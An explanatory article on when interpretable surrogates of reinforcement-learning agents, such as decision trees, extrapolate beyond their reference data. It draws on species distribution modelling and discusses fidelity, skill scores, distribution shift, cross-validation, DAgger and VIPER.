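# Detecting when an interpretable surrogate of an agent is extrapolating beyond its data

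## Agents, surrogate models and the data behind them

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that people fit to the outputs of a more complicated system so that they can study the simple model instead. In AI, the complicated system is often an agent, a program that acts repeatedly in some environment, and the surrogate might be a small decision tree. Researchers compare the tree with the agent on a collection of situations, so they know how well the two agree in those situations and in ones much like them. In other situations, the tree still gives answers in the same form, with no indication that nobody has checked them against the agent.

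Ecologists face a similar problem when they fit models of where a species lives to data from surveyed places, then apply those models to other continents or to the climate projected for 2080. They have developed measures to flag predictions that extrapolate beyond the data. Whether these measures would work for surrogates of agents depends on how closely the two problems match.

### Agents and their surrogates

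An agent observes a state, chooses an action, reaches a new state and chooses again. The state is the information the agent has at that moment, usually a list of numbers. For a car on a motorway, these could give its speed, the distance to the car in front and the positions of cars in neighbouring lanes. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025). A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy assigns each state probabilities over the actions, π(a | s). In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward after each action.

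When there are very many possible states, the policy is usually a neural network, which nobody can understand by looking at it. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes a learning agent hard to predict or trust even when a separate safety mechanism blocks its dangerous actions. Soares, Angelov and colleagues, who worked with a highway-driving agent from Ford, note in *Explaining Deep Learning Models Through Rule-Based Approximation and Visualization* that validating and certifying self-driving cars also calls for models whose workings people can follow.

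Some researchers train agents whose policies are readable from the start. Others keep the opaque agent and fit a surrogate to it, which leaves the agent's performance unchanged, but the surrogate may differ from the agent. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and counted 34 works that fit a surrogate to a policy, half of which use a decision tree. Researchers have since applied this approach to agents built on language models. For example, *ATLAS* (2026) presents a method for recovering readable behavioural models from the logs of an agent that probes computers for security holes.

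Suppose that engineers record a driving agent in simulation and fit a tree with three leaves to its choices. The numbers here are invented.

- If the gap to the car ahead is more than 40 metres, keep the current speed.
- If the gap is 40 metres or less and the car's own speed is at most 20 metres per second, ease off.
- If the gap is 40 metres or less and the car's own speed is above 20 metres per second, brake.

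A reader can learn a good deal from this in a few seconds. Speed seems to make no difference to the agent's choice while the road ahead is clear. Close behind another car, the agent either eases off or brakes, depending on its speed. A passenger who asks why the car braked at 25 metres per second with a gap of 35 metres can be told that it would have kept its speed if the gap had been 45 metres.

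The reference data are the states, with the agent's responses, that the engineers used to fit and check the tree. Suppose they cover speeds from 10 to 30 metres per second. The braking rule has no upper bound on speed, so the tree predicts "brake" for a car at 45 metres per second as well as for one at 25. The engineers have seen the agent brake at 25 but have no data on what it does at 45. It may brake, swerve or do something unsafe there, and the tree would still predict "brake".

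*Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) gives a rule for a highway agent that says to move to the left lane when the time to collision is below 10.48 on the left, 4.23 ahead and 3.5 on the right. Instead of taking states from ordinary driving, the researchers generated states close to the points where the agent switches from one action to another. An agent in normal traffic may seldom go near those points, and rules fitted to normal traffic would then leave them vague. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure that collects states from runs of both the agent and the surrogate tree. Researchers therefore partly decide what the reference data cover, and a reader cannot determine that coverage from the finished rules alone.

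### Species distribution models

A species distribution model uses the environment of a place to predict whether a species can live there. Beery, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Species Distribution Modeling for Machine Learning Practitioners*, break it into three parts. The first is a set of records of where people have seen the species and, in better data, where they looked and did not find it. The second is a look-up step that replaces each location with a list of environmental values, such as the 19 climate variables in WorldClim, a global database with a resolution of about a kilometre. The third is a statistical or machine-learning method that fits a function from those lists to a score between 0 and 1, high where the species occurs. Users generally read the score as how suitable the habitat is, but Beery and colleagues warn that it is typically not the probability of finding the species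 there.

*Species Distribution Models* (Elith and Leathwick, 2009) distinguishes geographic space from environmental space, in which two neighbouring sites may lie far apart because one is much wetter than the other. After the look-up, a model with purely environmental inputs works only in environmental space. The region of that space which the sampled data cover is the environmental envelope. Some of the earliest numerical models, from the 1980s, were little more than a box around the environmental values at which people had recorded the species. Ecologists used the box to map where the species was likely to occur.

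Elith and Leathwick use "interpolation" for ecologists' predictions at unvisited sites within the range of environments they have sampled, and in the same general period. They consider these predictions reliable enough for most decisions if the data and model are reasonable and the correlations between predictors are stable across the area. Prediction for new environments is extrapolation, which they call inherently risky because no observation in the data supports it directly.

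Ecologists still extrapolate, because many questions that matter to conservation concern conditions outside the envelope. They may need to know where an invasive weed could spread next, or which reserves will still suit a rare bird when the climate has warmed. Elith and Leathwick concede that species distribution models are among the few practical ways to approach such questions. *Future climate change and the distributional shift of the common vampire bat*, for example, fitted a model to recorded locations of the bat and to WorldClim's climate variables. It then projected the model to 2040, 2060 and 2080 under six global climate models and four scenarios of social and economic development.

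The bat model and the driving tree are built the same way. People record how a complicated system, whether a neural network or an animal population with its predators and history, responds under the conditions they happen to encounter. They fit a simple model to those records, then rely on it under conditions they did not record. Both models take lists of numbers as inputs, so it makes sense to ask how far a new case lies from the recorded ones.

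### Two forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the reference data and those that come later. The joint distribution of the inputs X and the response Y splits into P(X), which describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y | X), which describes how the response depends on the input. Either part can change without the other.

A change in P(X) is called covariate shift. The model receives new inputs, or familiar ones in new proportions, as when the driving agent moves from the simulated motorway to a road with faster traffic. A change in P(Y | X), called conditional shift or concept shift, means that the same input now produces a different response. For example, developers may retrain the agent to brake at 60 metres instead of 40. The response may also change with the weather if the agent reacts to rain, which is not an input to the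 tree. Conditional shift can arise in many ways for species too. Elith and Leathwick mention that different factors may limit a species in a new region, that its relations with competitors and other species may change, and that it may evolve.

Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *FLUXtrapolation*, measured both forms in data from 207 sites where towers record the exchange of carbon, water and energy between ecosystems and the air. For the inputs, they trained a classifier to tell the training data from the test data. The more accurate the classifier, the more the inputs have changed. For the relation, they fitted a prediction model to the training data and compared its error on held-out training data with its error on the test data, after giving each test point x the weight

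w(x) = (1 − s(x)) / s(x),

where s(x) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that x belongs to the test data. The weights bring the test inputs into roughly the same proportions as the training inputs, so extra error that survives the weighting points to a changed relation.

They applied this to three kinds of test: later years at the same sites, new sites picked at random, and the 40 warmest sites. The change in the inputs grew in that order, but the change in the relation did not. For evapotranspiration, the water that plants and soils give off, the relation changed more in the later years and at the warmest sites than at the random new ones. Someone judging by the inputs alone would have wrongly picked the later years as the safest case.

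Fries and colleagues set the weight to zero where the training and test inputs barely overlap, since there is nothing there to compare. So where the inputs are wholly new, the data cannot show whether the relation has changed, because nobody knows what it was in that region before.

### Cross-validation

Model builders normally judge a model on data they held back from fitting. In cross-validation, they split the reference data into parts called folds, fit the model on all but one, and score it on the one left out. They repeat this until each fold has been left out once, then report the average score. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) observe in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* that most mapping studies in ecology and the geosciences choose their models by cross-validation alone, and often judge the final map by it as well.

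Soares and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to test their surrogate of the Ford agent on 256,960 simulated driving states. The surrogate's rules picked the agent's action in 98.94% of these states, a measure of agreement called fidelity. Even within this data, that figure needs careful interpretation, because the agent chose "maintain" in about 85% of the states and a surrogate that always chose "maintain" would therefore score about 85%. Agreement was 66.7% on the rarest action, a lane change to the right combined with braking, which had only 102 examples.

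The held-out score gives no information about states unlike the recorded ones, because every held-out state comes from the same collection as the states used for fitting. For example, if no recorded speed exceeds 30 metres per second, no fold includes a higher speed. Two surrogates that give the same answers throughout the sampled region and opposite answers everywhere outside it would therefore get identical scores on held-out data.

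Real models behave in nearly this way. Ecologists fitted six common algorithms to the same global records of *Ligustrum lucidum*, an invasive privet, and plotted the suitability each one predicted against mean annual temperature and annual precipitation. The six give similar values inside the sampled climates but often differ outside them. A generalized additive model, a random forest and Maxent, a widely used method for such work, all show unrealistic rises in suitability where heat and rainfall are extreme. A Gaussian process and a support vector machine assign moderately high suitability to combinations of temperature and rainfall far from any in the data. Because the records were identical, the disagreement comes from the mathematical form of each algorithm rather than anything observed about the plant, and a team that fitted only one of the six would not have seen it.

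Matsui (2026), in *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*, tested cross-validation directly on three invasive plants that have long been established on several continents. Matsui fitted Maxent models on some continents, used them to make 56 predictions of the plants' distribution on others, and compared the outcomes with cross-validation on randomly chosen folds. The measure was the AUC, roughly the chance that a model ranks a place where the species occurs above one where it has no record. Every model had a cross-validated AUC of 0.8 or more, which counted as good here, but results varied widely on the continents not used for fitting.

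In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) fitted decision trees to two hand-written driving policies, which they treated as opaque, on five simulated tracks. When fitted on data from all five tracks, even heavily pruned trees matched the policies more than 90% of the time on average. A tree fitted on the largest track alone also did well on the others, but one fitted on the smallest did poorly. The researchers suspect that the smallest track offered too few arrangements of vehicles to bring out everything the policies do.

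Random folds are also a weak test when the data are clustered, because each held-out point has close neighbours in the fitting data. Spatial cross-validation separates held-out points from those used for fitting, for instance by holding out whole blocks of the map. Linnenbrink and colleagues cite a global map of nematode abundance for which R², the share of variation the model accounts for, was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial ones. Recordings of agents can have the same problem, since a car's state barely changes in a tenth of a second.

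Better folds don't always make cross-validation's estimate of accuracy reliable. Linnenbrink and colleagues also simulated forest biomass in the Amazon basin, so they knew the true value everywhere and could compare it with each estimate. Even spatial cross-validation overestimated the model's accuracy when the model had to predict for a region entirely separate from its data.

The gap also appears in applied work. *Projected shifts in climatic suitability of olive* reports a test AUC of 0.78 for its model. The researchers then compared the climate used to fit the model with the climate projected for 2071–2100 under the most extreme emissions pathway. This comparison, not the AUC, showed that the projected climate in high Alpine areas and parts of the Sahara and southern Egypt fell outside the climate used for fitting. The researchers advise treating the predictions there as highly uncertain.

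## What makes a surrogate's explanation valid at a given state

The explanation the passenger got from the three-leaf tree holds only if the agent brakes with a 35-metre gap and keeps its speed with a 45-metre one. The validity of an explanation at one state therefore depends on the surrogate agreeing with the agent at that state and at the nearby states the explanation mentions. A fidelity score averaged over all the reference data may be a poor measure of agreement at those states.

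### Fidelity over a chosen distribution of states

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines fidelity by taking the usual calculation for accuracy and putting the opaque model's outputs in place of the true answers. For agents, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, count matching actions, as Soares and colleagues did. Both scores are averages, so they depend on which states go into them and how often. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, makes this dependence part of the definition. Write g for the surrogate and μ for a probability distribution over states. The surrogate's expected disagreement with the agent's policy π is then

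D(μ) = E[ d(g(s), π(s)) ], with s drawn from μ,

where d measures the disagreement at a single state. If the surrogate and the agent both return an action, d can be 0 when the actions match and 1 when they differ, and 1 − D(μ) is the familiar percentage. If both return a probability, as in Burger's experiments, d can be the squared difference, so that probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.09. Fidelity is high when D(μ) is low.

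The distribution μ can differ from the one the fitting data came from. Engineers can fit a tree to normal traffic and score it only on near-collisions, and the tree may do well on one set and badly on the other.

Suppose they divide the states into regions A₁ to A_K that don't overlap. The overall disagreement is the average of the regional ones, each weighted by its region's share of the states:

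D(μ) = μ(A₁) D(A₁) + … + μ(A_K) D(A_K).

A region with 2% of the recorded states can add at most two percentage points to the error rate, even if the surrogate is wrong in every one of them. For example, the Ford agent's rarest action accounts for 0.04% of the recorded states. The surrogate got a third of them wrong, which lowered its overall fidelity by only 0.013 percentage points.

Burger measured this effect around individual explanations, using a small neural network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, and fitted a separate surrogate around each one. The surrogates were logistic regressions, which can only draw a straight boundary between the two classes. Burger fitted each surrogate to the network's decisions at 3,000 random points scattered around the explained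 point, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and scored it on 4,500 fresh points from the same distribution.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of scored points | Mean squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.0536 |

The overall figure is the weighted sum of the three above it, apart from rounding. It is about half the disagreement near the explained points, where a reader would apply the explanation. At the explained points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average.

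The inner region gets so little weight because it is small. In two dimensions, a circle of radius 0.3 contains 1 − exp(−0.3²/2), or about 4.4%, of such a scatter of points. With ten variables, still few for an agent, the same radius would contain fewer than two points in a billion. The immediate surroundings of the explained state would then have almost no effect on an average over a scatter that wide.

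Burger chose points on the network's decision boundary, where a straight line is likely to fit a curved boundary worst. Points deep inside one class might well show a smaller gap, or none. But an agent switches from one action to another at the boundary, and people often ask about the states there.

Other kinds of surrogate can also perform well on average but poorly in some regions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested a language model trained to answer surveys as people would. Its agreement with real respondents, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives. The subgroups were small, and the researchers call the differences suggestive.

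### Skill relative to a constant predictor

Fidelity can also be high because the agent does the same thing nearly everywhere. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents that Qian and colleagues trained chose the same action throughout, so every surrogate matched it and the comparison was uninformative.

Weather forecasters deal with this by comparing a forecast with a simple reference, and Burger adapts their method to surrogates. Target-Model Skill is

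TMS = 1 − D(g) / D(r),

where D(g) is the surrogate's disagreement with the model under study and D(r) is that of a reference predictor r on the same states. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means that the surrogate does worse. A natural reference is a constant, such as the agent's most common action. For the Ford agent, always predicting "maintain" is wrong in about 15% of states and the surrogate is wrong in 1.06%, so its skill is about 1 − 1.06/15, or 0.93. For the Ms. Pac-Man agent, the constant makes no errors at all and skill is undefined.

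Burger's constant guess was the network's average probability over the fitting points. The logistic surrogates' mean skill relative to this guess was 0.742 overall but only 0.258 within 0.3 of the points they were meant to explain. Near those points, the surrogates disagreed with the network only about a quarter less than the constant guess did.

A rule can have low skill and still be accurate. Suppose the driving agent keeps its speed in 99% of states with a gap above 40 metres. The tree predicts "keep the current speed" in all of them, and so does the constant reference. The tree's skill there is therefore zero, although its rule is right 99% of the time. It makes sense to report skill alongside raw fidelity and to name the reference.

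Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, a paper since retitled *Faithful to What?*, uses a score of the same form for linear surrogates of neural networks:

λ = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where f is the network and g the surrogate. The variance of the network's output is its mean squared distance from its own average, so λ is the surrogate's skill relative to a constant set at that average.

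One of Eshbaugh's networks predicts the median house value of Californian districts from census data such as income, house age and location. To test extrapolation, Eshbaugh trained the network and its surrogate only on districts in the middle 80% of incomes, then scored them on the poorest and richest districts as well. Although both tails lie outside the training data, fidelity fell to 0.289 only in the low-income tail and was about 0.65 in both the middle and the high-income tail.

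Some of the drop in the low tail may come from the denominator. If the network's predictions vary less among poor districts than among others, the same absolute error gives a lower λ there.

### Action, reason, performance and support

Someone who presents a surrogate's explanation may be claiming that the surrogate matches the agent's action in this state, that it gives the agent's reason, that the agent acts well, or that the reference data support the surrogate here. Fidelity is direct evidence for the first claim, and only over the states checked.

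A surrogate can match an agent's actions without using the same information. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) raises this objection to surrogates in general, arguing that an explanation model can perform almost identically to the original while relying on completely different features. *ReasonX* (2026) gives a small example in which two decision trees both classify the same person as earning more than $50,000. One tree, a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.921 to a more complex model, uses the person's education, while the other uses age.

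Burger found the same thing in surrogates of a single model, a random forest that predicts income. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted a small linear surrogate to similar records, then fitted another after shuffling each column of those records, which breaks up the relationships between features. The two versions disagreed with the forest by almost the same amount on held-out records (0.00642 and 0.00656). But the feature with the largest weight changed for 20.4% of the people, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a new sample of the original records. For the people whose top feature changed, the two surrogates explained the same decision differently, and fidelity scores this close can't be used to choose between them.

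An agent can act well for the wrong reason, and this can stay hidden until conditions change. In the game Pong, the program moves the enemy paddle to follow the ball, so their heights are strongly correlated. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that agents trained on the game learn to judge the ball's height from the enemy paddle. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) shows an agent that has a perfect score but moves the wrong way and misses the ball when the enemy paddle is hidden.

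A surrogate tree that used only the ball's height could match this agent in nearly every state of an ordinary game. The tree would suggest that the agent relies on the ball's position, and recordings of ordinary games would provide little evidence against this. If the enemy were hidden, however, the tree would predict the correct move and the agent would make the wrong one. The tree's mistaken explanation therefore causes very few prediction errors within the reference data but many outside them.

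A map of which parts of the screen influence the agent is also not enough to establish that an explanation is valid. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports such maps for a Pong agent. They marked the ball and both paddles as important, which looks like a sensible strategy, but the agent could not return the ball once the opponent's paddle was hidden.

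*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how well 11 language models can stand in for one another, both in their answers and in the reasons for them. The researchers gave the models yes-or-no questions about short texts, then removed one sentence at a time to see how much each removal shifted the answer. Across pairs of models, the median agreement (squared correlation) was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. Some of the agreement on answers reflects that both models often got the question right. On questions that both models answered correctly, agreement was higher for the effects of removing sentences than for the answers. These surrogates are themselves opaque models, so the figures may not carry over to small trees.

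A faithful surrogate of a bad driver predicts bad driving, so a valid explanation doesn't show that the agent acts well. A surrogate's own performance also doesn't show how well it describes the agent. Qian and colleagues let two surrogates take over from one of their agents in a lunar landing game. A decision tree earned 45.6% of the agent's score, and a logistic regression earned 198.4%. But the tree described the agent better by the measure of agreement, agreeing with it in 78% of states, compared with 73% for the logistic regression.

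Eshbaugh's linear surrogate also predicted real house values more accurately than the network in the high-income tail, where its root-mean-square error was 0.086 lower. The network was more accurate in the middle and in the low-income tail. Judged by its accuracy on real prices relative to the network, the surrogate would have looked best in the high-income tail, even though its fidelity to the network was no higher there than in the middle.

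A state has support when the reference data include enough states like it, by whichever measure the user has chosen. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, checked support and agreement separately. Their agents were language models placed on a circle. Each agent read a description of where the others were, then chose to move forward, stay or move back. The researchers used three forms of description and fitted a surrogate to the responses to each. All three surrogates predicted the agents' responses to held-out test states well enough to pass. The researchers then checked whether the fitting data contained close neighbours of the states that groups of 17 interacting agents had reached, and whether the agents had responded consistently to those neighbours. Only one surrogate had adequate coverage, and the researchers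 stopped work on the other two.

A surrogate can be right even at states its data doesn't cover. Eshbaugh's surrogate had no data from the richest districts, but it matched the network there about as well as it did in districts in the middle of the wealth range.

A surrogate can also be wrong at states that its data support. The one surrogate that passed Ezaki and colleagues' coverage check still made a systematic error, predicting "stay" in states where the language model moved. It had correctly learned that the model mostly stays put when the others form two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle. Other measurements showed that the model starts moving again when the groups differ by as little as 2% of the total, so nearly identical states can require different predictions. Revising the surrogate to distinguish these cases improved its average predictions in new runs. In Burger's crescents,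 the fitting points were densest around the explained point, with about 130 within a distance of 0.3. The surrogate still fitted worst there, probably because no straight boundary could follow the network's boundary.

If people can still query the original model, they can check agreement around a state directly. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest box around an explained input within which the explanation's fidelity stays above a threshold θ everywhere:

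maximise w, subject to fidelity(x) ≥ θ for every x within w of the explained input on each variable.

Their procedure queries the model at points inside a trial box. If every point passes, it tries a larger box, and if one fails, it tries a smaller one. The result is only probable, because the queries can miss a small region of disagreement. If the explanation fails in 1% of the box, 500 uniformly random queries all miss that region about 0.7% of the time. If it fails in 0.01% of the box, they all miss it about 95% of the time.

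This is close to what a reader of an explanation wants to know, since it sets a minimum for the box rather than an average. But each explanation requires many queries, and some of the queried inputs may not have appeared in the original model's training.

### What the agent has seen and what the surrogate has seen

An agent learns from its training data, while its surrogate has only the reference data, which people usually collect after the agent has finished training. A new state may resemble states in both sets, in one of them or in neither. For example, the driving agent might have trained at speeds of up to 40 metres per second, while the engineers recorded it between 10 and 30 and also generated some artificial states to test the braking rule.

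| | In the surrogate's reference data | Not in the reference data |
|---|---|---|
| **In the agent's training data** | 25 m/s with a 35-metre gap, as in ordinary traffic | 38 m/s, which the agent met in training but the engineers never recorded |
| **Not in the agent's training data** | 25 m/s with a 1-metre gap, which the engineers generated artificially | 45 m/s, which neither has met |

Qian and colleagues built their reference data to be familiar to both the agent and its surrogates. They ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes, recorded every state it visited and fitted the surrogates to all of those states. Held-out fidelity is most informative about states like these.

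An agent that learns by trial and error enters many situations early in training that it later avoids, so recordings of only the finished agent will contain few of them. If something pushes the agent back into such a situation, it may respond competently even though the surrogate has no relevant data. Ezaki and colleagues' experiment is the nearest real example, because the interacting agents reached states not covered by the data used to fit two of the surrogates. The researchers did not measure how familiar those states were to the language models.

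Fitting a surrogate to artificially generated inputs can cause the reverse problem, in which the surrogate has plenty of data on cases that the original model has never received and never will. In another of Burger's experiments, which used census records, adding random noise to five numerical features produced physically impossible records about 73% of the time. Most had negative capital gains or losses. Many real people have zero for both, and noise makes each zero negative half the time, so at least one becomes negative in three cases out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, but resampling from similar real records produced no impossible ones.

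The model's responses to such inputs may be a poor guide to its other behavior. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify*, describe this problem in training a small language model to imitate a larger one. The small model writes solutions to mathematics problems, and the large one gives feedback on each step. The feedback becomes unreliable when a solution is very different from anything the large model would write. On solutions that ended in a wrong answer, the large model's predictions were highly uncertain.

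Eshbaugh's income tails were new to both the network and its surrogate. The two can make different errors there, or one can do better than the other, as the surrogate did in the richest districts.

An extrapolation flag for the surrogate compares a new state with the reference data, so it is meant to catch both cases in the right-hand column of the table, at 38 and 45 metres per second. It can't distinguish between them because it doesn't use information about the agent's training. A flag at 38 metres per second is a reason to doubt the tree's explanation of the agent, but the agent itself may be driving well.

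The flag should not go off for the car with a 1-metre gap, provided the engineers generated enough states like it. The tree may describe the agent's behaviour there correctly, but that behaviour may be erratic, and catching it takes a separate detector for inputs unlike those the agent was trained on. That detector would not flag the state at 38 metres per second, which resembles the agent's training data but not the tree's, so an engineer who relied on it to decide when to trust the tree would get no warning.

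## How surrogates of AI systems are fitted and how they fare on new inputs

Policy distillation means fitting a simpler model, the surrogate, to a trained agent's policy. Published procedures differ in which states they include in the reference data. Some record only what the agent does on its own, some also let the surrogate act, and one uses a few dozen selected states. Two surrogates with the same fidelity score may therefore have been fitted to data from quite different parts of the state space.

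### Copying the agent's recorded actions

The simplest procedure is to run the agent, record each state and the action it chose, and fit a classifier that predicts the action from the state. Researchers often fit decision trees with an algorithm called CART. It tries every variable and threshold, picks the split that best separates the actions, and repeats this within each of the two groups until the groups are nearly uniform or the tree reaches its size limit. In the driving example, the first split falls at a gap of 40 metres because this separates the "keep speed" states from the rest.

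CART places thresholds only between recorded values. If no recorded car went faster than 30 metres per second, no split can fall at 35, so the outermost leaf extends to any higher speed. This is why the braking rule has no upper limit. CART also never splits on a variable that stayed constant in the recordings, even if the agent would react strongly to a change in it.

Copying works well while the agent stays in control, but problems can start when the copy takes over. Suppose the tree eases off the accelerator in a state where the agent would have braked. The gap shrinks to 8 metres, which never happened while the agent was driving, so the recordings contain nothing similar. The tree's next choice is then more likely to be wrong too, and the car may move further from the recorded states.

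Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how much this can cost. Let ε be the share of the agent's own states in which the copy g picks a different action, and let T be the number of steps in an episode. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Then

J(g) ≤ J(π) + T²ε.

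At each step, the chance that the copy makes its first mistake is about ε, and that mistake can lead to further mistakes at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Summing over the T steps gives a bound of T²ε on the extra loss. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 units. If a mistake added one unit of loss and had no effect on later steps, the expected extra loss would be only Tε, or 0.1.

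The bound describes the worst case, but errors can compound seriously even in simple tasks. Ross and colleagues cite the example of a model that predicts a sequence one item at a time. The model receives the correct previous item during fitting but its own previous prediction in use, so one error leads to others. For the same T and ε, the formula for this example gives about 4.7 errors on average.

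The effect can also be mild. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree fitted to a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network can apply any force within its range, but the tree can only choose from a limited set of fixed forces. On identical recorded states, the tree's forces correlated strongly with the network's. But when the tree controlled the cart, the pole swung between two angles without falling. The network held the pole almost upright, so the tree kept it in positions that the network mostly avoids.

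When people use a surrogate only to understand an agent, the agent's own actions still determine which states occur. The surrogate's mistakes therefore don't build up, and its agreement with the agent on held-out recordings is a fair measure of its accuracy under ordinary conditions. Mistakes can build up if the surrogate replaces the agent, or if someone runs it forward in a simulator to predict what the agent will be doing a minute later.

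### VIPER

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to let the copy act and to record what the agent would have done in the states that the copy reaches. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed this into VIPER, an algorithm for extracting decision trees. It works as follows:

1. Run the current tree for a fixed number of episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the agent runs instead.
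2. Ask the agent which action it would take in each of these states, and record that action as the correct one.
3. Add the new records to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a sample from the combined records, favouring states where a wrong action would be expensive.
5. Fit a new tree to this sample and go back to step 1.

After the last round, the researchers keep the tree that does best in cross-validation. In the driving example, the first tree lets the gap shrink to 8 metres. The engineers query the agent in that state and the agent brakes, which gives them a relevant example for training the next tree.

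The sampling in step 4 uses estimates of future reward. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the agent's policy from then on. V(s) is the total expected if the agent also chooses the first action. VIPER samples each state in proportion to

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a,

which is the loss from the worst available action. Suppose that V is 90 on an empty road and the worst action lowers the total to 88, while close behind a lorry V is 80 and the worst action, a crash, lowers it to 0. The weights are 2 and 80, so the state behind the lorry is 40 times as likely to enter the sample.

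The weighting lets a small tree concentrate on decisions with large consequences. In the video game Pong, after 80 rounds of 10 episodes each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that earned the maximum score of 21. DAgger, which lacks the weighting, needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score.

Bastani and colleagues also construct a task in which the number of mistakes a copy makes is a very poor predictor of how much reward it loses. The agent walks left along a corridor and turns off to collect a reward. A copy that always goes left agrees with the agent in every state but one, yet it misses the turn and earns nothing. Another copy, which always goes right, disagrees with the agent almost everywhere but finds a different reward nearly as large. Bastani and colleagues judged their extracted trees by reward, which suited their aim of replacing the network with a controller they could verify.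 But the copy that always goes right would be wrong at almost every step if it were used to explain the agent.

VIPER's loop widens the reference data around the agent's usual path. It adds states that a slightly mistaken driver would reach, and readers of an explanation may well ask about these, for example what the agent would do if it had got too close. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger's result as better aligned with the expert across the full range of states encountered. That range includes only states the agent and the trees can reach from the simulator's usual starting conditions, so if no car in the simulator can exceed 30 metres per second, more rounds will never produce a state at 45.

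Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* that the states added to extend coverage affect the tree's structure, even though the agent may never encounter some of them. A tree with a limited number of leaves may use several of them for situations that arose only because an early tree drove badly, leaving fewer for the agent's ordinary behaviour.

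Li and colleagues therefore fit their trees only to states that the agent visited. They still weight mistakes by loss, but they use the loss from the action the tree picks, V(s) − Q(s, a), instead of the loss from the worst action. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) presents a similar method for linear surrogates that records the agent's episodes once and gives more weight to actions with a higher expected return.

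VIPER's sampling also makes it hard to judge coverage from the combined records. A state in which all actions are equally good has a weight of zero and is never sampled. The records might contain thousands of empty-road states, where the choice of action hardly matters, while the sample contains only a few of them. The tree's rule for empty roads could then fit the agent poorly, even though a distance measure computed from the full records would classify those states as familiar.

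### Which states recent fidelity scores cover

SILVER (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) fits its surrogates to very few states. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended it to video games with up to 18 actions. The method relies on Shapley values, which divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs by averaging the effect of adding each input to every possible combination of the others.

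Qian and Zhao recorded 1,000 episodes and calculated 16 Shapley values for each state, one for each feature that a neural network had extracted from the screen. They grouped the states by these values into as many clusters as there were actions. For each pair of clusters, they found the state closest to the midpoint between the two centres and queried the agent for its action there. They then fitted trees and regressions to these boundary states alone. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so each of its surrogates was fitted to 36 states. RoadRunner has 18 actions, which gives 153 states.

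Qian and Zhao averaged fidelity over 100 episodes, so their measure covers far more of the game than the states used for fitting. Fidelity varied widely. A logistic regression matched one Ms. Pac-Man agent's action 82.9% of the time, while a tree matched a RoadRunner agent's action only 54.7% of the time but scored slightly more points than the agent.

With ReShap, Qian and colleagues dropped this selection and fitted surrogates to every state the agent visited. One of their Ms. Pac-Man trees predicts action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The agent chose action 7 in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that meet these conditions. A plain-English explanation, of the kind the researchers generate with a language model, describes this as a high-certainty scenario for the agent. But the percentage describes only the recorded states. The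 rule sets no upper limit on feature 13, so a state with a value of 500 would get the same prediction and the same 99.7%, even if no recorded value came near 500.

Researchers may also publish a different tree from the one they score. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut down to three levels for legibility but report fidelity for the full trees, so readers have no fidelity score for the printed versions.

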